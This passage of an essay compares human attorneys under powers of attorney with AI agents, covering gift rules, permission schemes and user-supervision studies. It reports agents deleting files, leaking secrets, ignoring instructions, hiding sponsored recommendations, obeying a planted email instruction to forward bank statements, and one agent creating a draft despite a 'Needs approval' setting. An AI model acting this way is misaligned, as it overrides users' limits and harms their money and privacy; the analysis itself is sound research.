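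Greed and family grievance recur throughout the judgments but have no close counterpart in the 290 reports. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) sees only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue their own interests. Kolt argues that the problem with human agents is usually motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence.

Some attorneys and some AI agents did not know the limits of their authority or misjudged its scope. Written rules were not enough in either set of cases. Audrey had signed a form that explained her duties, and in 56 of the AI reports the agent didn't follow the user's instructions. One coding agent explained that it tended to "skip the step of checking the rules" while solving a problem. This is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because an agent can generate a plausible explanation for an error just as it generated the error.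 Attorneys' explanations of their own errors aren't always reliable either.

Many attorneys in the judgments failed to do something they should have done, such as pay the care home, keep receipts or give their mother spending money. The AI agents mostly did too much. They overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and exploits, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Part of this contrast arises because Zhong and colleagues looked for misuse of file access, so an agent that forgot to pay an electricity bill would not have appeared in their collection. An agent like Ellen's, which has bills to pay and letters to answer, could easily fail in that way too.

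The choice of material also helps to explain why nobody in the 290 reports, apart from outside attackers, seems to be making money at the user's expense. The company that runs an agent has interests, even if the agent has none. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350 for one with all the right features, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive shop, perhaps including a commission. The user is probably pleased with the purchase, which is within budget, and has no visible damage, such as a missing file, to report on GitHub.

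*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 study by Wu and others of 23 language models that made shopping recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from the user. Some promoted payday loans when the business running the system told them to in hidden instructions. The models could favor a sponsored product without lying outright, by leaving out the cheaper option or describing the sponsored one more warmly.

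So AI agents, like attorneys, can misuse their authority for someone's profit as well as by mistake. In *Re SF* the man who held the authority also took the profit, whereas an AI agent can steer purchases so that a company profits. A user who looked only for signs of greed in the agent's behaviour would miss this, as would a permission scheme that checked only whether a purchase was under the limit.

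### Is hostile text like undue influence?

Someone other than the attorney or the company may also cause an overreach. In law, undue influence is roughly pressure or abuse of trust that leads a person to agree to something they would not have chosen freely. With powers of attorney, people usually worry that a relative will pressure the principal, but the attorney can come under pressure too. A brother in debt might beg his sister, who is their father's attorney, for a loan from their father's account, or a salesman might charm her into a bad investment.

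AI agents face a related danger called prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an email to Ellen contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward her bank statements to a certain address. Her agent might follow that instruction even though Ellen never gave it.

Cheong and colleagues treat this as a form of "third-party capture", in which an agent serves an outsider. A human agent usually has a motive, such as a bribe, the promise of future business or a wish to avoid conflict, but an AI agent can serve an outsider without one. It cannot verify with certainty who its user is, its model processes the user's request and the outsider's text together, and its training has rewarded it for responding to instructions.

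In experiments by Shapira and others (2026), agents disclosed 124 emails, containing social security numbers, bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called a request urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult the owner first but complied with the outsider anyway. That looks like an attorney giving way under pressure. Desai and Riedl are less alarmed by the same experiments. They point out that malicious users started all the harmful acts, that success often took considerable effort, and that some attempts failed. Both readings can be right, because an attack that takes an hour of work is still worthwhile if it opens a bank account. An attacker can also use the version that worked against thousands of other agents with almost no extra effort, which isn't possible with attorneys.

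The resemblance to undue influence is therefore only partial. A sister who lends her father's money to her brother knows that the request came from him, and gives in because she loves him or can't bear the argument. An agent that follows a line in an email may not have distinguished that line from its user's wishes. It is more like a bank clerk who acts on a forged letter. A few days to think or a word with a solicitor might help the sister, but a delay would do little for an agent that still mistakes the email for its user's instructions. Its safety has to come partly from limits that hold even when it makes that mistake.

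Hostile text was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports, far fewer than wrong goals or wrong scope. Some of those 21 were presumably demonstrations by researchers rather than real thefts. But the count could also be too low, because the victim sees nothing unusual when an attack quietly copies a password. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the cases users never discovered typically involved stolen credentials.

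### What agency law has to offer

Lawyers disagree about how much the rules for people who act on behalf of others can help to control AI agents that do similar work. The dispute is not mainly about whether software is already an agent in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

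Kolt thinks the rules of agency law can help identify what goes wrong. Instructions are nearly always incomplete, so the Restatement requires an agent to interpret them reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask her. The duty of loyalty fills many of the remaining gaps, so the principal doesn't have to list every way the agent might take advantage of her.

An example from Desai and Riedl illustrates the rule on interpretation. At three in the afternoon, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS charged $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant probably had implied authority to use it, because a reasonable person in the same position could have believed the boss would agree.

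Ellen's standing rules would let her agent accept the discount that ties her to her internet company for two years. But accepting it would probably fail the legal test, which is whether a reasonable assistant would believe that Ellen had agreed to such a contract. A careful assistant would ask her.

Kolt is less hopeful about applying the law's methods of enforcement to AI agents. An employer can pay a human agent for good results, watch for bad ones and sue or dismiss the agent who causes them. Bonuses and the threat of prison don't motivate an AI agent. If a developer gave it money of its own so that it had something to lose, it might protect that money against the user's interests, which is the kind of conflict that agency law tries to prevent. Monitoring is also harder when an agent works faster than any person can follow. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal systems that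 would make AI agents' activity more visible and divide liability among the people who build, operate and use the agents.

Desai and Riedl also reject applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms to avoid and look to engineers for solutions. An agent usually deals with a shop through an API, an interface that determines which requests the shop's computers will accept and from whom. Online commerce already has ways to check identity and payment, and an agent can't complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation. Developers also train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure of whether an AI agent is acting for someone.

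They criticise an earlier draft of Kolt's article for overlooking such technical controls and paying too little attention to the outsiders who deal with agents. They also warn that if courts treat software as an agent in its own right, companies will blame it to avoid liability. Air Canada tried something like this when it didn't want to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

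Kolt has a good answer to both points. The article uses agency law to analyse the problem and does not propose making software a legal agent. Technical controls at the seller's end protect mainly against purchases the seller doesn't want. Ellen's internet company would gladly accept a two-year contract from her agent, and no API would check whether she wanted one.

The best reply for Desai and Riedl is that developers can test software. They could give an agent thousands of purchases in which a more expensive shop pays commission, count how often it chooses that shop, and retrain it if the number is too high. Nobody can test a nephew this way before making him an attorney. The test would work only for conflicts that developers had thought to include, but they would still know more about the agent than families know about most attorneys on the day they sign.

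### When the developer also controls the agent

Cheong and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Agency law assumes a principal who gives instructions and an agent who follows them. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the app and the suppliers of the tools it uses. None of these fits the legal role of agent on its own, and the user has no contract with most of them. The AI company has also shaped the model's reasoning from the start, which is a more direct influence than an outsider can have on a human agent through bribery or persuasion. Cheong and colleagues conclude that an agent subject to so many influences can't give the user undivided loyalty.

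Desai and Riedl discuss the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which ranked the platform's instructions first, the app developer's second and the user's third. In one example from the rules, a shop's assistant properly declined to help a customer buy a competitor's product. Desai and Riedl note that, in legal terms, such an assistant would be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

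Human agents can also answer to more than one party, as when an estate agent works for a firm or a lawyer hires another lawyer. Cheong and colleagues accept that such arrangements can be complicated, but point out that the law can treat each link in the chain as a relationship between one principal and one agent. With an AI agent, several companies shape the same decision at once, and the user can't see where one company's influence ends and the next begins.

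Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that current agency law can't deal properly with the developer's role, but argues for adapting that law rather than abandoning it. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over an agent that is supposed to be acting for the user.

An agent who serves two principals already needs the informed consent of both. A court or legislature could extend that idea by requiring developers to tell users whose interests an AI agent will favour, and when. A daughter might still choose an attorney who works for the company that runs her father's care home, but she would want to know that before deciding.

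Cheong and colleagues could answer that consent means little when users can't check what they are told. A company might announce that its agent never favours sponsors while a business that uses the agent adds hidden instructions to favour them. Cheong and colleagues therefore want technical systems that let outsiders verify who is accountable, clearer disclosure, and new rules for dividing liability among the companies involved. Disclosure and verification would work best together, so Lee and her critics disagree mainly on whether the result should still be called agency law, which matters more to courts than to someone choosing an agent.

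Cheong and colleagues also stress that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment can't deter it. Attorneys in England and Wales don't have much to fear either. *Financial Abuse of People lacking mental capacity* found that police and prosecutors played very little part in cases of financial abuse. Courts could remove an attorney, appoint a deputy and try to recover the money, but little else generally happened to the abuser. The son in *Re SF* told a judge that his mother's estate was effectively his, so he evidently didn't expect to be punished.

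The companies behind AI agents, at least, have money and reputations to protect, and they can more easily afford to compensate users. It is harder to prove who caused the loss. If Ellen's agent steered her towards the more expensive of two internet contracts, the cause might be the model's training, the app's hidden instructions or a sentence that the internet company had slipped into its email. She would have to find out which it was before she could know whom to blame.

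## Grants that are wider than the task

A woman who wants her daughter to pay the bills during a hospital stay can easily end up giving her the power to sell the house. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), an American model law from the Uniform Law Commission (NCCUSL), includes an optional standard form that lists thirteen subjects, among them real property, banks, insurance, lawsuits, retirement plans and taxes. The principal can initial each subject she wants to include, or initial a single line marked "All Preceding Subjects" to grant them all.

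Each subject covers more than its name suggests. An attorney with authority over real property can sell, rent out or mortgage the principal's home. One with authority over banking can close accounts, open new ones and borrow against the principal's belongings. Authority over any subject also lets the attorney sign contracts, settle legal claims and read the principal's mail. A principal who skips the form and writes that her attorney may do anything she could do herself grants all of these general powers too, according to *Don't Get Burned*, an article on Colorado's version of the Act.

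The Act's other rules widen the grant further. Unless the principal specifies otherwise, the power takes effect at once, continues after she loses capacity and does not expire with time. It also covers property she acquires later. If she inherits a second house ten years after signing, her attorney can sell that one as well.

People who fill in a free form without advice may not know any of this, but lawyers draft broadly too. *The Power of Attorney*, a chapter in a legal practice book, explains that powers written for estate planning are generally extensive, to give the attorney flexibility. If the document leaves a gap, a principal who has lost capacity can't sign another to fill it, so the family may have to ask a court for a guardian, which the power of attorney was supposed to avoid.

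In *Barbetti v. Stempniewicz* (2022), Massachusetts's highest court held that a trust an attorney had created was void because the power of attorney did not explicitly authorise the attorney to create one. *An Act Clarifying a Right of a Durable Power of Attorney* (2026), a fact sheet from MassNAELA, the state's association of elder law attorneys, describes a bill to confirm that attorneys can create trusts when the document expressly lets them. A lawyer who has read the case has good reason to include every power a client might conceivably need.

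### Gifts

Suppose a widow has given two of her grandchildren $20,000 each towards a first home. By the time the third is ready to buy, the widow has dementia and her attorney is her daughter, who is that grandchild's mother. If the power of attorney doesn't mention gifts, the daughter may think her mother would want to treat the grandchildren equally, while her brother may think she is taking money from their inheritance for her own son. A clause allowing "reasonable gifts" wouldn't settle the argument, because they could still disagree about the amount and about whether the daughter should decide on a gift to her own son.

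When the Uniform Law Commission reviewed American state laws before drafting the Act, it found them diverging on six topics, including authority to make gifts. A survey of lawyers then drew 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions, and more than 70% agreed that an attorney should need express authority to make gifts.

English law gives attorneys a small power to make gifts without any special wording in the document. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, they can give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people related to or connected with the principal, including themselves. They can also give to charities that the principal supported or might have been expected to support. The value must be reasonable in the circumstances, particularly the size of the principal's estate. A principal can narrow this power in the document but can't widen it, and larger gifts need the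 approval of the Court of Protection. In England the daughter would probably have to apply to the court before helping with the third home.

These limits still leave room for disagreement about what is reasonable, and some attorneys ignore them, as the Court of Protection judgments showed.

### The powers that an attorney has only if the document names them

Section 201 of the Uniform Act takes the opposite approach to the English rule. An attorney can make no gifts at all unless the principal has expressly allowed them. The same goes for the other specific-grant powers:

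- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime
- creating or changing survivorship rights, which pass jointly owned property to the surviving owner
- changing who will receive assets such as a life insurance payout
- passing the attorney's authority to someone else
- giving up the principal's right to certain survivor benefits, such as those under a pension
- exercising powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for other people, if she is allowed to delegate them
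- refusing property left to the principal, in states that choose to include this item.

The drafters chose these acts because each can reduce the principal's property or change who inherits it. Some are easy to miss while she is alive. If an attorney changes the beneficiary of her life insurance, for instance, her bank balance stays the same, and the previous beneficiary may find out only after her death.

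The standard form lists these powers separately, under a warning that begins "CAUTION", and the principal must initial each one she wants to grant. According to the comments, this is meant to make her aware of how significant the powers are and less likely to grant them by accident. The initials also help outsiders, since an insurer asked to change a beneficiary can at least look for them. The Act generally obliges banks and others to accept a notarised power of attorney without investigating the attorney, and the drafters offered the stricter rules on dangerous powers as one of the safeguards in return.

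Initialling the line for gifts gives the attorney only a limited power to make them. Unless the document provides otherwise, gifts to any one person can't exceed the annual exclusion from federal gift tax, which is $19,000 in 2026, or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift for tax purposes. The widow's third grandchild would therefore get $1,000 less than the other two. But the cap applies to each recipient separately, so an attorney could give nine relatives a total of $171,000 a year. The only other protection is that gifts must match the principal's objectives or, if the attorney doesn't know them, her best interest, based on factors such as her future needs and her history of giving.

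Another default rule prevents attorneys from using any of these powers to benefit themselves or people they must support, unless the attorney is the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant. The drafters wanted a husband, for example, to be able to continue the family's annual gifts. The exemption helps honest families, but it also covers the children and grandchildren who so often serve as attorneys. *Powers of Attorney*, a chapter in a Virginia practice book, mentions that these powers may cause tension in second marriages. A second wife with the power to change beneficiaries could redirect her husband's life insurance from his children to herself.

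### Do specific grants reduce abuse?

In 2008 AARP published *Power of Attorney Abuse: What States Can Do About It*, which compared state laws with the new Act. Staff from AARP and the American Bar Association, with an advisory committee, identified 21 provisions in the Act that protect against abuse or promote the principal's autonomy. Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation, a legal website, summarises the three problems these provisions address: attorneys usually control most of the principal's property, nobody oversees them once the principal is incapacitated, and the law is unclear about their duties to her. AARP (2008) concluded that a large majority of state laws lacked protections for people granting financial powers, and urged states to adopt the Act.

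Only New Mexico and Idaho had adopted the Act by then, according to NASGA (2008), a group that campaigns against guardianship abuse. AARP's North Carolina office later counted 23 states, and others, including Michigan and Vermont, followed. By 2026, roughly 30 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it.

No published study appears to show that specific grants reduce misuse. The 2008 comparison looked at the contents of state laws and the earlier survey at what lawyers wanted, but neither counted thefts before and after a state changed its law. Such a study would be hard to do well, because most American powers of attorney are unregistered and the Act changes many things at once. If reported abuse fell after a state adopted the Act, the cause might be the rule on gifts, the longer list of people who can ask a judge to review an attorney's conduct, or a cut in the budget for investigations.

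The case for specific grants therefore rests on how they are expected to work. They probably help most with honest attorneys, who learn that they can't make gifts, and with careless principals, who might otherwise allow gifts without noticing. They can also help relatives recover money, since an attorney without gift authority can't easily defend a transfer as a gift.

The extra initials do much less to stop a determined thief. Selling a house isn't a specific-grant power, although the house is often the most valuable thing an older person owns. On the Act's form, the sale of Mrs F's home in Oregon would have come under "Real Property", one of the thirteen ordinary subjects. Her grandson didn't need extra initials to wrongly keep part of the money. *Florida's adoption of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a law journal article on the weaknesses that remained after Florida's reform, concludes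 that the best further step would be to educate principals and attorneys better. That would help people who misunderstand the form, but it wouldn't do much to stop people like the grandson.

### Permissions that follow the software

Users of AI agents also grant authority under broad headings, but the headings come from the way software is built. A user connects a mailbox, a folder or a payment card. What she cares about is what might happen as a result, such as losing money, upsetting a friend or being unable to recover a photograph. The same technical permission can cover both trivial and serious actions:

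| Permission | Routine use | Serious use |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Find the water bill | Open a password-reset link |
| Send email | Thank a neighbour | Accept a two-year contract |
| Change files in a folder | Rename a receipt | Overwrite the only copy of a manuscript |
| Use a payment card | Pay the usual bill | Pay a stranger |

Lawmakers had a similar difficulty with bank accounts, because a transfer to a plumber and a transfer to a grandson may look the same to the bank. Section 201 treats the second differently if it is a gift. A permission scheme could likewise require separate consent for consequences such as paying someone new, deleting something permanently or entering a contract. The software would then have to detect a contract even if the agent accepted it by replying "yes" to an email.

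Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that the usual access tokens suit AI agents badly because a token's contents are fixed in advance, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed. They propose limiting the resources an agent can reach and attaching conditions to each delegation. For example, an agent might be able to edit proposals but not budgets, or read an employee's mail only from inside the company's network. They back the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial sets of rules. The tests don't address whether an ordinary user could write sensible conditions.

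One common reason for granting too much in a power of attorney is that a principal who develops dementia can't add powers later. This reason is weaker with AI agents, because a user who is well and reachable can start with a narrow grant and widen it as needed. If Ellen's agent lacks a permission it needs, she can add it in a minute. Once Ellen has dementia herself, though, a gap in her agent's permissions becomes as hard to fill as a gap in a power of attorney.

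### What researchers propose and what companies sell

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ from one user to another. It illustrates why this matters with a company whose agent may send customers' passport details only to recognised airlines. Applied to everybody, that rule would frustrate a customer who books through a small specialist travel service, but would still be too permissive for one who never wants to share a passport number.

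They started with 30 papers and proposals and dropped nine that didn't describe a concrete system of this kind. For each of the remaining 21, they recorded how users set the rules, how the software turns those choices into rules it can apply, and how it enforces them. Designers mostly pursued three aims. Twelve systems were designed to save users work, usually by letting them write rules in plain English or by predicting what they would want. Eleven expressed the rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforced them deterministically, which generally means that ordinary code or the user's own decision determines whether an action complies, rather than another AI model's judgment.

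None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three aims. Michael and Roesner think that a system could, but the aims are in tension. For example, a user can write "Don't share anything embarrassing" in five seconds, but ordinary code can't enforce it until somebody has decided what counts as embarrassing. An AI model may get that decision wrong, and leaving it to the user gives her the work the system was meant to spare her.

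Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial products in late May and early June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT and ChatGPT agent mode, which operates a web browser. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the trial and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then asked for simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting.

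The products tended towards one of two extremes. Ordinary ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, they found no permissions to set for the remote browser, where ChatGPT did things without asking that needed approval elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. Codex offered a middle way, an AI reviewer that could approve actions for the user. It was off by default and, once turned on, applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have it approve file changes while still approving emails herself.

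Claude had a separate setting for each permission, but one of them was misleading. When the setting for creating email drafts was "Needs approval", Claude still created a draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the request as not requiring approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

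This user had chosen a setting that appeared to rule out inferring permission from a request, although a human assistant can often do so and an unsent draft does little harm. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time. A principal can at least read her power of attorney and see which powers she has initialled.

The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' code, and the products change often. The walkthroughs also came before the launch of Muse and dots, whose makers advertise finer control.

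### People share more than the task needs

Better settings would help only if people chose them well. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans, recruited online, to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, each participant decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of information with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers discarded two people's answers as invalid.

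In five of the 20 scenarios, the assistant requested information that the task didn't need. Participants had good reason to be careful, because they had just answered questions about their attitudes to privacy and every scenario included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

Even so, only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary, and only 8.9% never withheld something the task required. Nobody got every decision right. People were more guarded with sensitive information, sometimes so guarded that the task became impossible. They refused to share necessary passport information 54% of the time and a necessary social security number 46% of the time.

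Participants shared unnecessary information partly because they didn't know what a task required. When they wrongly believed a piece of information was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. But even when they correctly identified information as unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time.

The tasks and the assistant were imaginary, and the researchers decided what counted as necessary. People might be more careful with their real passport numbers, or less careful without the warnings. The study covered only information sharing, so it doesn't show how people would limit spending or deleting. Still, it suggests that a clear description of each request wouldn't be enough to prevent excessive grants.

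Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could make the decisions instead. Their system combined a language model, which was given a user's earlier choices and answers about privacy, with a method that looked for patterns among similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but a program that always answered yes would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were permissions to share. The data also left out every answer in which the user wanted the assistant to ask again, and those may have been the hardest to predict.

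The system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Across the whole data set, that is about 350 unwanted disclosures and 780 needless refusals. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests and left the rest for the user to answer.

Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce what the user would have chosen. If she tends to share her employment history with any tool that requests it, the software will learn to share it too, and will do so faster. Wu and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and expect users to stay involved in some decisions.

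### "Pay my bills"

Ellen could write the limits herself. Suppose her payment card has a limit of $8,000 and she gives her agent the simplest possible grant, which is to use the card to pay her bills. The card permission doesn't distinguish between a bill and anything else, so a mistake or a planted message could cost her up to $8,000. For electricity, a narrower grant might look like this:

| Limit | Ellen's rule |
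|---|---|
| Payee | The account her electricity company has used for the past year |
| Amount | No more than $150 in a calendar month |
| Purpose | Electricity supplied to her home |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |

Ordinary software can check the payee, the amount and the date. If it does so reliably, Ellen can lose at most $150 a month under this rule, and the money would go to a company she knows, which could refund it. The limits have to apply at the point of payment. If they exist only as instructions to the language model, the agent may ignore them, as happened in some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

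The purpose is harder to check. If the company adds a $12 repair plan to the bill, the payment still goes to the right account and may be under $150. Someone or something has to read the bill and decide whether a repair plan counts as electricity. A bill based on a misread meter would also get through if it was small enough. No spending limit would stop the agent from accepting a two-year contract by email, because accepting it doesn't involve a payment.

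The rule also doesn't cover what the agent should do when money runs short. If Ellen has $200 and owes $120 for electricity and $140 for home insurance, her rules might allow either payment. A daughter acting as attorney might ask the electricity company for another week to pay, because she knows a lapse in the insurance would be worse.

The narrow grant would also block payments that Ellen wants. If her bills come to $155 in December, $180 in January and $165 in February, the agent has to stop and ask her three months in a row. She could raise the limit to $200, but then a mistaken bill of $190 in July, when she normally pays $95, would go through. She could set a different limit for each month, but that would take more work. If the company changes its bank, the agent will refuse to pay the new account. That is the right response if a fraudster emailed the new bank details, but a nuisance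 if the company did.

Three extra questions a year about electricity wouldn't bother most people. But if the agent handles 20 tasks a day and similar rules block one in 20, Ellen will get a question every day, and she may start loosening the rules to make the questions stop.

The expiry date protects her if she forgets about the agent, but it can also do harm. If she is in hospital on 1 January 2028, the agent will stop paying her bills and they will pile up, as care home fees did in the cases where attorneys neglected their duties. And if the agent finds her a cheaper electricity company, which is one of the things she wanted it for, she will have to write a new rule before it can pay the first bill.

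## When the principal is the only supervisor

Even a carefully limited power of attorney needs somebody to notice if the attorney ignores the limits, and the law mostly leaves this to the principal. While she is well, she can check her bank statements and revoke the power, but a durable power matters most once she can do neither. Purser (2023) writes that enduring powers can make financial abuse easier and leave adults who have lost capacity more vulnerable.

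In Queensland, as in the US, nobody automatically takes over supervising the attorney when the principal loses capacity. *Enduring Powers of Attorney* (Tilse, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) notes that the state has no general register of these documents and no ongoing monitoring of attorneys. Once the principal has lost capacity, anyone worried about an attorney's conduct can go to a tribunal, but that depends on someone noticing a reason to worry.

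### Suspected abuse in 234 tribunal files

*Financial abuse and older people with impaired capacity* (McCawley, 2006), a doctoral thesis, examines how suspicions of financial abuse arise. It covers 234 cases about older people with impaired capacity that Queensland's Guardianship and Administration Tribunal heard in 2002–03, and statistically compares the cases of suspected financial abuse with the rest.

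Sixty of the cases (about 26%) involved suspected financial abuse. These commonly reached the tribunal only after the abuse had happened. Usually odd behaviour or a conflict had made the applicant pay closer attention to the older person, so discovery depended partly on luck.

Suspected abuse occurred regardless of the older person's gender, age, marital status or type of impairment, both in care homes and in the community. Access to the person's assets mattered more than physical access to the person, so a son in another city who can log in to his mother's account may be a greater risk than a neighbour who visits her every day. Close relatives, especially adult children, were the main abusers, though some of the harm came from not knowing how to manage another person's money.

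Having a formal power of attorney didn't protect people, and in some cases the abuser used it to take their money. This is less surprising if abuse depends on access, because the document is meant to give access.

McCawley explains the pattern with routine activities theory from criminology, which holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone who might notice and step in. When a principal loses capacity, her attorney can still reach her savings, but she can no longer guard them. Several of McCawley's recommendations would have other people help guard them, for instance by training care workers to detect abuse and encouraging banks to monitor for it. Others would teach families how to manage a relative's money, which would help those who do harm by mistake.

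The 26% figure applies to people whose affairs had already come before a tribunal, and McCawley limits the conclusions to them. Tribunal files, like published court judgments, probably underrepresent powers of attorney that worked. The study therefore can't establish the risk of granting a power of attorney, or whether people with one suffer more abuse than people without one.

### Principals who could watch but don't

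Many principals don't supervise their attorneys even while they still can. For *Substitute Decision Making and Older People* (1999), Setterlund, Tilse and Wilson gathered the views of 375 older people and carers in Queensland, mainly through focus groups. Only three of the 45 groups understood the rules in detail. In more than half, most people confused an enduring power with an ordinary one, or an attorney with the executor of a will. Mrs B, a frail woman of 89, had signed a letter that let her daughter collect her pension and do her banking. She didn't know whether she had also signed an enduring power of attorney, but she trusted her family to "do the right thing".

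That trust discouraged people from checking, because asking a son to explain a withdrawal can sound like an accusation. Some frail residents of care homes were relieved to hand over their affairs and didn't want to know the details.

One nursing home resident did monitor her finances, but without much success. She withdrew money to pay her bills, then found that her daughter-in-law, one of her attorneys, had already paid them. She worried about her affairs because the daughter-in-law "goes too far", but couldn't remember why she had given her the power.

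Most participants whose relatives had used an enduring power for them were satisfied with it, and the researchers did not think abuse was widespread. But people who never look at the accounts would probably be satisfied even if the power were being abused.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Empowering futures* (2024) is based on an online survey of 3,029 adults about enduring powers for financial decisions, including 537 current or former principals and 522 current or former attorneys. Of the principals, 21% had never reviewed their power, and 29% had nobody they would feel comfortable talking to if they became worried about their attorney. In a representative sample of Australians, only 48% knew that a principal who still has capacity can revoke the power at any time, and a principal who doesn't know this has less reason to monitor the attorney.

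Principals were also overconfident. They were more likely than anyone else to say they knew a lot about these powers, and more likely to get the facts wrong. A third of them thought someone could grant a power after losing capacity. People with no experience of a power made fewer such mistakes, partly because they more often answered "don't know".

An attorney who understood the job well would need less supervision, but many start out unsure of it. Of 226 attorneys who were using a power when surveyed, only 26% said they had understood their responsibilities very well when they began, while 68% thought they had understood the principal's wishes very well. One attorney had recently signed for both parents and still hadn't read the paperwork.

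Tilse and colleagues found a similar gap in a smaller survey. About half of principals thought the official form and guidelines explained the attorney's role adequately, but only a quarter of attorneys (about six of 23) agreed. That is a small sample, but these attorneys were better educated than most, and the researchers expected people with less schooling or weaker English to find the form harder. In Queensland at the time, the attorney didn't have to sign when the principal made the power. Two-thirds of principals had added no special conditions, and one interviewee said the reason was trust in the attorneys.

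### Three ways to supervise an AI agent

Most users of AI agents are like a principal who still has capacity. They could check what the agent does, but may lack the time, attention or knowledge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such users keep better control by judging each action as it comes up or by writing standing rules beforehand.

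In August 2026, 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry each supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day. It dealt with their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Everyone saw the same 18 proposed actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

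One group of participants had to approve or refuse every action. For the next group, an AI model had already approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the participant. The last group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

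| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

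Yan assigned the first participants to the groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The later recruitment doesn't seem to have caused the result, because the gaps were larger among the 94 people from the first round, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

### Why fewer prompts didn't mean more protection

The 35 participants who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. These participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to approval prompts, and the participants approved 133 of them. Users had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

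The rules reduced the number of prompts by about seven per person, but five of those seven were for the harmless actions that fell outside the categories. Participants still had to decide on most of the overreach, and they approved it more often than the other groups did. If they had approved overreach prompts at the same rate as the group that judged every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. The whole shortfall therefore came from how people answered the prompts, not from the rules.

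Yan's experiment can't establish why the participants who wrote rules were so willing to approve overreach. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" for certain actions and so didn't see those prompts, which would raise the approval rate among those who did. But that can't be the full explanation, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Fatigue doesn't explain it either, since the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of the overreach. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risks.

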